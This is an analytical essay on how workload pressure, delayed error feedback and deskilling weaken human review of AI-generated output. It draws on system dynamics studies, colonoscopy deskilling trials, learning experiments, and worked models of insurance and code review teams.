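Rahmandad points out that less testing would look better in a model that ignored what happens after release, since developers never have to redo work whose errors nobody finds. An organisation that counts only cleared drafts would have the same reason to prefer careless review.

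### How the search for the best workload overshoots

The simulation shows how managers can damage a team by trying to find its best workload. Rahmandad and Repenning call this the adaptation trap. It develops in five steps:

1. Managers add features or tighten the schedule. Developers work faster and take shortcuts, and output rises.
2. More errors go out with the next release. It takes at least a few months to reach customers, and customers need more time to run into the errors.
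3. Managers compare output before and after the change, find that it has improved, and add more work. They stop when more pressure no longer raises output.
4. That workload is too high to sustain, because the output they measured did not yet include the cost of the repairs.
5. The repairs arrive and take developers away from new features. The higher targets are still in place, so unfinished work piles up and the pressure keeps rising.

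Managers may follow the evidence at every step and still set the wrong workload. How far they overshoot depends on how long errors take to appear and how often they raise the load. If errors take six months to appear, a manager who raises the load monthly will do so six times before seeing the effect of the first increase, while one who raises it every six months will do so once.

A team working at its maximum output also has no slack to absorb surprises, so even losing a few key people could push it into firefighting.

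Rahmandad expects erosion to be more likely if staff can easily cut corners, if the people doing new work also have to repair old errors, and if new work builds on old work. AI review often meets the first condition, because a reviewer can shorten a check without anyone noticing. Whether it meets the second depends on who handles complaints. The third applies much more to software than to insurance, where a wrong decision on one claim rarely makes the next claim harder to judge.

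The interviews document pressure, shortcuts and a heavy burden of repairs at Alpha, but the managers' search comes from the model, and Rahmandad does not trace it month by month there. Alpha had also been through several acquisitions and mergers, while Beta was sold as part of a larger product, and these differences may also have affected their quality. Rahmandad acknowledges that two cases from one company cannot show how common the trap is.

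### An insurance supervisor who raises the load every month

No study here tests the adaptation trap in AI review, but the insurance example shows how it might work. The ten reviewers have 300 hours a week between them and start with 1,000 drafts a week, or 100 each. As before, 5% of drafts contain an error, and each missed error comes back after six months and takes five hours to repair. The supervisor raises the weekly load by 100 drafts each month for six months. The reviewers still clear every draft by spending less time on each, using the hours left after repairs.

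| Month | Drafts per week | Check per draft | Errors missed per week | Complaints per week | Repair hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 11.5 minutes | 19 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 9.4 minutes | 29 | 10 | 50 |
| 9 | 1,600 | 7.7 minutes | 35 | 19 | 95 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 5.7 minutes | 43 | 29 | 147 |

For six months, every figure the supervisor is likely to watch looks good. The team clears 60% more drafts with the same staff, and complaints stay at ten a week. Because complaints per 1,000 drafts fall from ten to about six, quality appears to improve even though the number of missed errors nearly triples.

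The team cannot sustain this load, however long each check is. Each draft takes time to check and, on average, some time for later repairs. This total is lowest, at nearly 14 minutes, when checks last about four and a half minutes. With shorter checks, the extra repairs take more time than the checks save. At best, then, 300 hours are enough for about 1,300 drafts a week. The supervisor passes this limit in month 4, three months before complaints begin to rise.

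A supervisor who set the highest load that reviewers could sustain would still lose most of the protection that review is meant to provide, because reviewers who check for four and a half minutes catch fewer than 40% of the errors.

### Measurements that would reveal the overload

The supervisor could learn about the decline sooner by measuring the checks themselves. The delays in the table apply to this example.

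| Measurement | Delay before it shows the decline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per check | A week or less | Experience also makes checks shorter |
| Errors planted among the drafts | About five weeks, with 20 planted a week | They may be easier or harder to spot than real errors |
| Second check of approved drafts | Several weeks or more, depending on staff | It takes many hours, because errors are rare |
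| Complaints grouped by the date of the decision | Six months | Many errors never lead to a complaint |
| Repair hours | Six months | They leave out repairs that other departments make |

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes much less work than checking approved drafts a second time. By month 6, the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 63%. A hundred planted errors before the increases and another hundred afterwards would usually be enough to show a drop of that size. The insurer would need to recheck about 3,000 approved drafts from each period to find the same decline, because the share containing an error rises only from about 1% to 2%. At 15 minutes each, rechecking all 6,000 drafts would take roughly 1,500 hours.

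Grouping complaints by the date of the decision helps the supervisor interpret them, though it doesn't make them arrive sooner. The complaints in month 9 are about decisions from month 3, when the team had 1,300 drafts a week. A supervisor who knows this will expect complaints to keep rising even if the load stays the same.

### When managers can learn the right load

Learning from results works well when the results come quickly. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated a manager who divides a fixed amount of staff time among three activities, such as production, maintenance and process improvement. The manager learned by one of four methods, ranging from repeating whatever had worked to estimating the best division statistically. Without delays, all four methods eventually achieved an average of at least 94% of the best possible result,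 compared with about 75% for dividing the time at random.

The researchers then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still assumed the effect was immediate. As the delay grew, all four methods eventually did worse than dividing the time at random, and the manager often settled on a poor division and stopped looking for a better one. The statistical method did better than the simpler ones, but it also failed because it attributed results to the wrong decisions.

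In further simulations, results worsened as the gap between the actual and assumed delays grew. A supervisor who knows that it takes six months to hear about errors is therefore better off than one who expects to hear within days. The simulated managers could not discover the actual delay, though a real manager might.

Faster feedback would also have helped the insurance supervisor. If missed errors had come back after one month instead of six, complaints would have risen from 10 to 17 a week by the time the load reached 1,300. The supervisor would have had a clear warning before passing the limit.

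Experiments suggest that delays distort managers' choices. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, had members of the public and experienced managers run a simulated service company. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies that produced results quickly. The managers were more confident in their existing beliefs, and did worse than the public when those beliefs did not match the simulation.

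An early report of this work, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes one experiment in which 249 people could run the company with low pay and simple jobs or invest in a more capable workforce. Investing cost more at first but was eventually 50% more profitable. People who faced longer delays chose lower pay and simpler jobs on average. However, delays and the other factors in the analysis together explained no more than 7% of the variation in people's choices and results.

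Some managers push for short-term results and suffer little harm. Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning (2016), in *Making the Numbers?*, modelled companies that sacrifice long-term investment to meet earnings targets. This had few lasting consequences for companies whose capability was above a certain threshold, but it could start an accelerating decline in those below it. A manager who has pushed a strong team hard without trouble may therefore have learned little about what will happen to a weaker one.

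Investing little in long-term capability can even be the right decision. Rahmandad (2015), in *Connecting Strategy and System Dynamics*, recalls a software entrepreneur who agreed that testing tools were important but said funding depended on early results. In a simple model of a company with fixed resources, the best policy was to put about 24% of them into long-term capability. When the company's resources depended largely on its own past results, the best share fell to as little as 7%, because early gains provided resources for further growth. A young company could make a similar case for light review of its AI output, but its customers might suffer much of the harm from the errors.

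### Recovering from an overload

Some organisations have escaped the capability trap. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was available 10 to 15% less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team at the company built a system dynamics model of the problem and turned it into a game in which employees ran a plant and saw the delayed effects of their decisions within hours.

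Repenning and Sterman report that maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that adopted it may have had keener managers to begin with, so the programme may not explain the whole difference.

A British Petroleum (BP) oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The employees who stayed also had a strong reason to improve the refinery, because BP had announced in 1996 that it would close it. Another company bought the refinery in 1998.

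Software can be harder to rescue. Rahmandad argues that once errors in old code are causing errors in new code, a team needs to invest heavily in repairs, and in many cases it may not be able to recover. Cancelling planned features can help, as it did in Black and Repenning's simulations.

The insurance team could still recover if the supervisor went back to 1,000 drafts a week when complaints first rose in month 7. But the errors that reviewers missed in the first six months would keep coming back, so repairs would climb from 64 hours a week to 147 by month 12, and checks would shrink from 14 minutes to nine. Checks would return to nearly 15 minutes in month 13, because the errors coming back by then would date from month 7, when the load was already lower. They would shorten again, to about 12 minutes by month 18, as errors missed during the shorter checks came back. A supervisor who judged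 the lower load by its first five months would probably conclude that it had made things worse.

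## How reviewers lose the skill to judge AI output

Overloaded teams lose skill because they skip training, but reviewers with plenty of time can lose it too. An insurance reviewer who has decided claims by hand for ten years knows which clauses are easy to misread and which hospitals tend to leave out documents. Once an AI system drafts every decision, the reviewer gets less practice deciding claims from the patient's file, and this knowledge can fade.

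The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of automation*. Automating a task usually leaves a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. To do this well, they need the skill that people build by doing the task themselves, but automation takes away their chance to practise.

When a machine takes over a task, people lose the ability to do or judge it through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. This loss can reinforce itself, because people who have become less skilled rely on the AI system more and then practise even less.

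A team can lose the skill to judge AI output through turnover, even if no reviewer forgets anything. Suppose two of the ten insurance reviewers leave each year, regardless of experience, and their replacements have only ever worked with AI drafts. After five years, only about three of the ten will have decided claims by hand. Because the replacements never had the skill, researchers study cases like theirs by comparing beginners who learn with and without AI, whereas they study deskilling by following experts over time.

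### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

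Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The same doctors then worked with the system on some days and without it on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

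| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, days without AI | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, days with AI | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before the change and in 145 of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

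However, a heavier workload might explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. In that case, the decline would be due to pressure to see more patients rather than deskilling. This would also help explain why detection with AI was no better than before the centres had AI.

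Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel might settle the matter, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and also suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

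Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost their skill. Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning the picture and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

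### Later colonoscopy studies

Two other studies found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients seen in rooms with AI to patients seen in rooms without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Detection rates without AI did not fall, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve.

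That improvement could hide some deskilling, since doctors may get better over three years for other reasons. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, which could mean that the system draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

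Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. These figures are consistent with a modest decline, but hard to reconcile with one as large as in Poland.

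The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear difference from the starting rate. The AI helped these doctors while they had it, but they learned little from it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

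The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling might disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit, such as waiting for the system to mark a growth. Such a habit is still harmful in an organisation that uses AI every day, but it should be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

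Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's irony, because the doctors still moved the camera and searched the bowel themselves, even on days with AI. A reviewer who only reads finished drafts gives up more of the original task and might lose more skill, but there is little evidence either way. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one.

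### Skills that juniors never acquire

Beginners are easier to study, because researchers can assign them at random to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All coded in Python at least weekly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

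According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work, which is close to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that these engineers learned to debug by fixing them.

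How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Twelve relied on it to write or debug their code and averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written and averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who worked by hand. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

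The quiz came minutes after the task, so the result shows what people learn in an hour, but not whether engineers who use AI for years become worse reviewers. Those engineers might learn the library later, or never need to know it in such detail.

Other experiments on learning have had different results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who had studied with AI did better on a test taken without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of the benefit remained a week later.

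*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this result with several others. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but made them worse when they later worked without it. This decline occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In another experiment, ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most of the students who benefited had used AI to explain concepts.

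Whether learners asked the AI for explanations or for answers could account for much of the disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak in each study because the learners chose how to use the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) avoids part of this problem by randomly varying the price of AI help while people solved logic puzzles. People improved least when help was cheap, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

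The AI system gives a junior insurance reviewer a finished draft whether the reviewer wants one or not, and a weekly target leaves little time to ask for explanations. These conditions resemble those in which people learned least, so an insurer that wants its juniors to become capable reviewers cannot assume that reading drafts will train them.

### The paradox of supervision at Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) looked for similar effects among its own staff. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it, so supervising Claude had become a large part of their jobs.

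Some Anthropic employees worried that relying on Claude was eroding the skills they needed to supervise it, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One said that they had learned how the whole system worked by debugging hard problems by hand, which meant reading a lot of code and documents that turned out to be irrelevant. Claude goes straight to the problem and skips that reading. Another worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely.

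A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior. According to Anthropic, only someone with judgement and experience could have recognised the danger. A reviewer without that experience would have had no reason to reject the solution, however long they spent reviewing it.

Others were unconcerned. One engineer said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. A senior engineer said juniors now asked for help less often but got better answers and learned faster. If so, losing contact with senior colleagues may harm juniors less than it seems, although people who ask Claude questions learn only about problems they have already noticed.

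The survey shows that people who supervise AI for a living take the paradox seriously, but it cannot show that their skill declined, because Anthropic did not test their skill. The answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn the loop between skill and reliance on AI into a mathematical model. It has two stocks. S is people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. A is the AI system's capability on the same scale as S. (Park and colleagues use other letters for skill and capability.)

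Skill changes at the rate

α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

The first part is learning. Its speed depends on α, and people learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know very little, because S + ε is then small, and again as they approach full competence. The small constant ε lets people with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which happens at speed β and increases with the share of tasks delegated.

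Delegation changes at the rate

γ(A − S)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (A exceeds S), and the constant γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The last part represents social pressure, with strength δ, which leads people to delegate more as others do. This pressure can make delegation grow even when people are slightly better than the AI.

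As long as A is below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and another in which they delegate everything and have no skill left. The tipping point between them depends on both skill and delegation.

Two groups can therefore end up in opposite states with the same AI. Suppose the AI's capability is 0.85 and the other parameters have the baseline values used by Park and colleagues (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5). People who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks are better than the AI, so they delegate less and less and reach full skill. If they instead start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10%, delegation grows faster than they can learn, and they eventually lose their skill.

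Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people who vary at random and sometimes have to work without AI because it fails. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when A was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 when A was 0.85, 0.16 when A was 0.90 and 0.05 when A was 0.95. They therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85. They rate GPT-4, released in 2023, at 0.86 on a set of exams and coding tests, and later models at 0.94 to 0.96, which would mean AI has already crossed that threshold.

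### Problems with the threshold and the evidence

The threshold depends heavily on the simulated people's initial skill and delegation. All of them begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, so an AI with a capability of 0.85 is slightly better than they are. Without random variation, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate very little keep their skill at any AI capability below 1, as Park and colleagues confirm in their supplementary analysis. They also varied other assumptions and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.93, but those tests do not remove the dependence on the starting point. An insurer with excellent reviewers and one with mediocre reviewers would face different thresholds, so neither could use 0.85 as a safety limit.

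The evidence for the speed of forgetting is also thin. Park and colleagues estimated β for four groups of people:

| Group | Decline in skill | Period | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Polish endoscopists | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| People who navigate by GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

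Each estimate comes from a single decline over a single period. For any such decline, some value of β will match it exactly, so the match is no evidence that the model is right, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the declines are also rough conversions. The GPS figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, and the pilots' figure treats 38% of pilots failing certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

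Extending such an estimate is risky, as the example of the endoscopists shows. At 2% a week, the formula behind the table predicts that their detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% within a year, but Okumura and colleagues saw no decline in three years. The full model would predict a smaller drop because it includes relearning on days without AI, which the formula leaves out.

Park and colleagues also compared the model with mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model has three adjustable numbers and accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounts for 98% but requires 30 numbers, so the model does better on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

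This test has little to do with AI, however. Park and colleagues used the share of people with internet access as D, and almost all the period was before AI chatbots were widely used. Having internet access is very different from delegating mathematics. Because D came from data, the test did not use the model's equation for delegation, which the model needs to produce a tipping point. Changes in schools and the pandemic may also have affected scores, and Park and colleagues say they cannot establish a cause.

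### How hard it is to recover lost skill

*The enrichment paradox* claims that lost skill is almost impossible to recover, and that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it. This assumes that learning requires existing skill. If ε, the term that allows for learning without existing skill, were zero, people who had lost all their skill could never learn again. That cannot be true of individuals, since every expert was once a beginner.

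Even with this assumption, the equation does not support the claim. With the baseline values and ε at 0.01, people whose skill has fallen to 0.01 get back to 0.5 about 78 time units after they stop using AI. Losing the skill takes longer, since people who delegate everything take about 154 units to fall from 1 to 0.01.

Park and colleagues report the 78 units themselves in one place, but elsewhere they say that raising skill from zero to 0.5 takes about 2,000. Solving the equation from zero gives about 92. Dividing 1 by αε, the speed of learning at zero skill, gives the larger figure, but this ignores how learning speeds up as skill returns.

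People stay dependent because they keep delegating while the AI is available and better than they are. The assumption about learning is more plausible for an organisation than for a person. If nobody on the insurance team can decide a claim by hand, a newcomer has no colleague to learn from and the team has to find teachers elsewhere. That could be slow and expensive, but the model includes no data on how long it would take.

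The model also assumes that people decide for themselves how much to delegate, but an insurer usually decides this for its reviewers. If the insurer fixes D, the share of tasks delegated, the tipping point disappears and skill settles at a single level. With the baseline values, this level is 0.85 if reviewers delegate 20% of their tasks, 0.41 if they delegate half and less than 0.01 if they delegate 80%. The loop returns if the insurer responds to falling skill by delegating more.

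In the model, a delegated task also gives reviewers no practice. But they do get practice if they compare a draft with the patient's file and work out their own answer instead of skimming the draft. How fast their skill declines may therefore depend on how closely they review, and so on the backlog and their trust in the AI system.

The basic loop survives. People who delegate more practise less, and if this makes them less skilled, they have more reason to delegate. Two similar teams could plausibly diverge in this way. Park and colleagues accept that nobody has observed the threshold and call it a hypothesis. Testing it would require following the same people for years while varying how much they delegate, then taking the AI away to see how quickly they recover. Such a study could also test whether regular practice without AI protects their skills, as the model predicts.

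### Fewer errors found and fewer objections

If reviewers do lose skill, κ falls and they miss more errors per hour of checking. They can make up for this only by checking each draft for longer, which a busy team has no time to do. The next section calculates how much difference this makes.

Lower skill also gives reviewers a reason to check fewer drafts. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the threshold for checking a draft at all, θ/(κK), rises as κ falls, other things being equal, because an hour of checking achieves less. A reviewer who thinks "I probably wouldn't spot the mistake anyway" is reasoning the same way.

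Reviewers who notice something odd may still hesitate to return a draft, because they have to explain what is wrong with it. A skilled insurance reviewer can point to the clause the AI system misread, while a less skilled one may only sense that the decision is strange. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that experts may see agreeing with an AI system as less risky than defending a decision to overrule it.

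A small study illustrates how people's confidence in an answer can exceed their ability to check it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months and gave them mathematical problems that they could use ChatGPT to solve. In the last round, with 23 participants, only 48% of answers to the most complex problem were correct. Participants' confidence that their answers were right was about 83%, and their confidence that they could prove it was about 69%.

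There was no comparison group without AI, so these gaps may reflect the difficulty of the problem. But if they also occur among professional reviewers, those reviewers will approve answers they know they cannot fully verify.

When a reviewer keeps an objection to themselves, the insurer also loses evidence that the AI system makes mistakes. It sees fewer returned drafts and may conclude that the work no longer needs experienced people. If it replaces reviewers who leave with cheaper staff who have never decided a claim without AI, the next reviewers will be even less able to object.

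## A worked model of a review team that tips into collapse

Several of these loops compete for the reviewers' hours. Two equations for the loop between repairs and checking are enough to show how a team can seem to cope for weeks and then stop checking altogether. The figures are invented, so the model illustrates a mechanism and does not forecast what any real team will do. It resembles Repenning's product development model, with checking in place of preventive work.

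### Repairs first, then checks

Suppose ten reviewers at a software company check code changes that an AI system has written. Each week they first repair the errors that escaped the week before. They then divide the remaining hours equally among the new changes, so the time they spend on each change in week t is

r_t = (C − R·E_{t−1})/V

C is the team's review capacity, 400 hours a week. E_{t−1} is the number of errors that escaped last week, and R is the time needed to repair each one, ten hours. Subtracting the total repair time from C leaves the hours for checking, and V is the number of changes the team must check in those hours. If repairs need more than 400 hours, r_t is zero.

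The checking time then determines how many errors escape this week:

E_t = V·p·e^(−κ·r_t)

A fraction p of the AI system's changes contain an error, here 10%, so V·p is the number of errors before review. The last factor is the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and it has the same form as the curve in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model. With a skill κ of 4 per hour, reviewers catch about half the errors in 10 minutes of checking, 74% in 20 minutes and 86% in 30 minutes.

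At 600 changes a week, the team settles at about 34 minutes per change and misses 6.4 of the 60 errors. Repairing the missed errors takes 64 hours, which leaves 336 hours for checking, or the same 34 minutes per change.

The team recovers from small disturbances. If ten errors escape one week, about eight escape the next and seven the week after. But if 32 escape, repairing them takes 320 hours, leaving less time for checks, so 35 escape the next week and 44 the week after. Those 44 take more than 400 hours to repair, so checking stops. The tipping point between recovery and collapse is about 29 escaped errors a week.

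After a collapse, all 60 errors escape every week and need 600 hours of repairs. Cutting the volume to 500 changes a week would not restart the checks, because 50 unchecked errors would still need 500 hours. To restart them, the company would have to cut the volume below 400 or stop sending new changes until reviewers had caught up on repairs.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model has no rule for how a team moves between its good and bad states. Here, last week's repairs provide one.

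### How large a surge the team can absorb

A single busy week can push the team past its tipping point. If 1,000 changes arrive instead of 600 and reviewers check them all, 26 errors escape and the team recovers. If 1,100 arrive, 32 errors escape and the team collapses, even though volume returns to 600 the next week.

A busier team has much less spare capacity to handle a surge, as Repenning and colleagues found in product development. A team that steadily receives 660 changes a week can absorb one week of 800 changes, but not one week of 850.

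*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) simulates a similar collapse in teams handling a stream of interruptions. The model is based partly on the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, where small disruptions piled up before one crew took off without clearance. In the model, unresolved interruptions cause stress. Some stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them worse at resolving interruptions, so more pile up. The simulated team recovered when interruptions rose by 100% for one minute, but collapsed when they rose by 120%.

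Ordinary variation in load could also cause a collapse. In one run with a constant average load, the team took more than 50 minutes to reach its tipping point and then collapsed within a few minutes. An average of 600 changes a week may therefore be unsafe if the weekly number varies widely.

Rudolph and Repenning's result depends on a law relating stress to performance, which they acknowledge psychologists dispute. The review team model does not rely on this law, because its reviewers work equally well throughout. The team collapses only because they run out of hours.

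Surges in AI activity could be far larger than these. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which automated monitors flag 5,000 problems while people can process about 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years, and the AI agents could cause further damage in the meantime.

### The highest volume the team can sustain

Each change takes r hours to check and, on average, Rp·e^(−κr) hours of later repairs. In a steady state, the two add up to the hours the team has for each change:

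r + Rp·e^(−κr) = C/V

Without any checking, the left side is Rp, or one hour of repairs per change. The first minute of checking saves κRp minutes of repairs, which is four minutes for this team. Each further minute saves less. The total is lowest when one more minute of checking would save exactly one minute of repairs, so that κRp·e^(−κr) = 1. Solving for r gives

r = ln(κRp)/κ

where ln is the natural logarithm. For this team, r is 21 minutes. Repairs then take 1/κ hours per change, or 15 minutes. A steady state with checking therefore exists only if

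C/V ≥ (1 + ln(κRp))/κ

The right side is 0.597 hours, or about 36 minutes, so 400 hours are enough for about 670 changes a week. Above that volume, the team cannot keep up however long or short its checks are. The limit of about 1,300 drafts a week in the insurance supervisor example comes from the same calculation.

The formula applies only if κRp is above 1. Otherwise even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute of repairs. Checking might still be worthwhile for customers, but it would never save the reviewers time.

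Naito's simpler condition, that V × r must not exceed C, leaves out repairs. Checking 700 changes at 34 minutes each takes 392 hours. A manager using that condition would conclude that the team can handle 700 changes a week with eight hours to spare.

### Raising the volume from 600 to 700

Suppose the company raises the volume to 700 in week 1 and keeps it there. Week 0 is the last week at 600.

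| Week | Repair hours | Check per change | Share of errors caught | Errors escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 34 minutes | 89% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 64 | 29 minutes | 85% | 10.2 |
| 2 | 102 | 26 minutes | 82% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 128 | 23 minutes | 79% | 14.8 |
| 4 | 148 | 22 minutes | 76% | 16.6 |
| 5 | 166 | 20 minutes | 74% | 18.3 |
| 6 | 183 | 19 minutes | 71% | 20.3 |
| 7 | 203 | 17 minutes | 68% | 22.7 |
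| 8 | 227 | 15 minutes | 63% | 26.1 |
| 9 | 261 | 12 minutes | 55% | 31.6 |
| 10 | 316 | 7 minutes | 38% | 43.3 |
| 11 | 400 | none | none | 70 |

The weekly increase in the number of escaped errors shrinks from 3.9 in week 1 to 1.8 in week 5, then grows again. At week 5 the team seems to be adjusting, and a manager who plots the errors might expect them to level off at about 20. Between weeks 8 and 11, the check falls from 15 minutes to nothing.

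The tipping point is 21 minutes per check. Until checks get that short, cutting a minute from each one saves more time than the extra repairs later take. Below 21 minutes, the extra repairs take longer than the time saved, so each cut forces a larger one. Even at 21 minutes, 700 changes need 418 hours of checking and repairs, and the team has 400. The team passes through this stage slowly because it is only 18 hours short.

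A smaller overload can therefore stay hidden for longer. Checking stops in week 21 at 680 changes a week, compared with week 5 at 800.

The company can still prevent the collapse by reversing its decision, but only until the start of week 9. If it returns to 600 changes then, the team recovers, because the 26 errors that escaped in week 8 are below the tipping point of 29. If it waits until week 10, the team has 32 errors to repair, and checking stops in week 12 despite the lower volume. The same deadline applies if the company instead adds an eleventh reviewer and keeps the volume at 700. In week 8, just before this deadline, reviewers still spend 15 minutes on each change and catch most of the errors.

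### Changing one figure at a time

The limit depends on four quantities. The table changes one of them at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Highest sustainable volume | Result at 600 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | Stable |
| Skill κ falls from 4 to 3 | 572 | Collapse |
| Error rate p falls from 10% to 5% | 945 | Stable |
| Repair time R rises from 10 to 20 hours | 520 | Collapse |
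| Repair time R falls from 10 to 3 hours | 1,353 | Stable |
| Capacity C rises from 400 to 440 hours | 738 | Stable |

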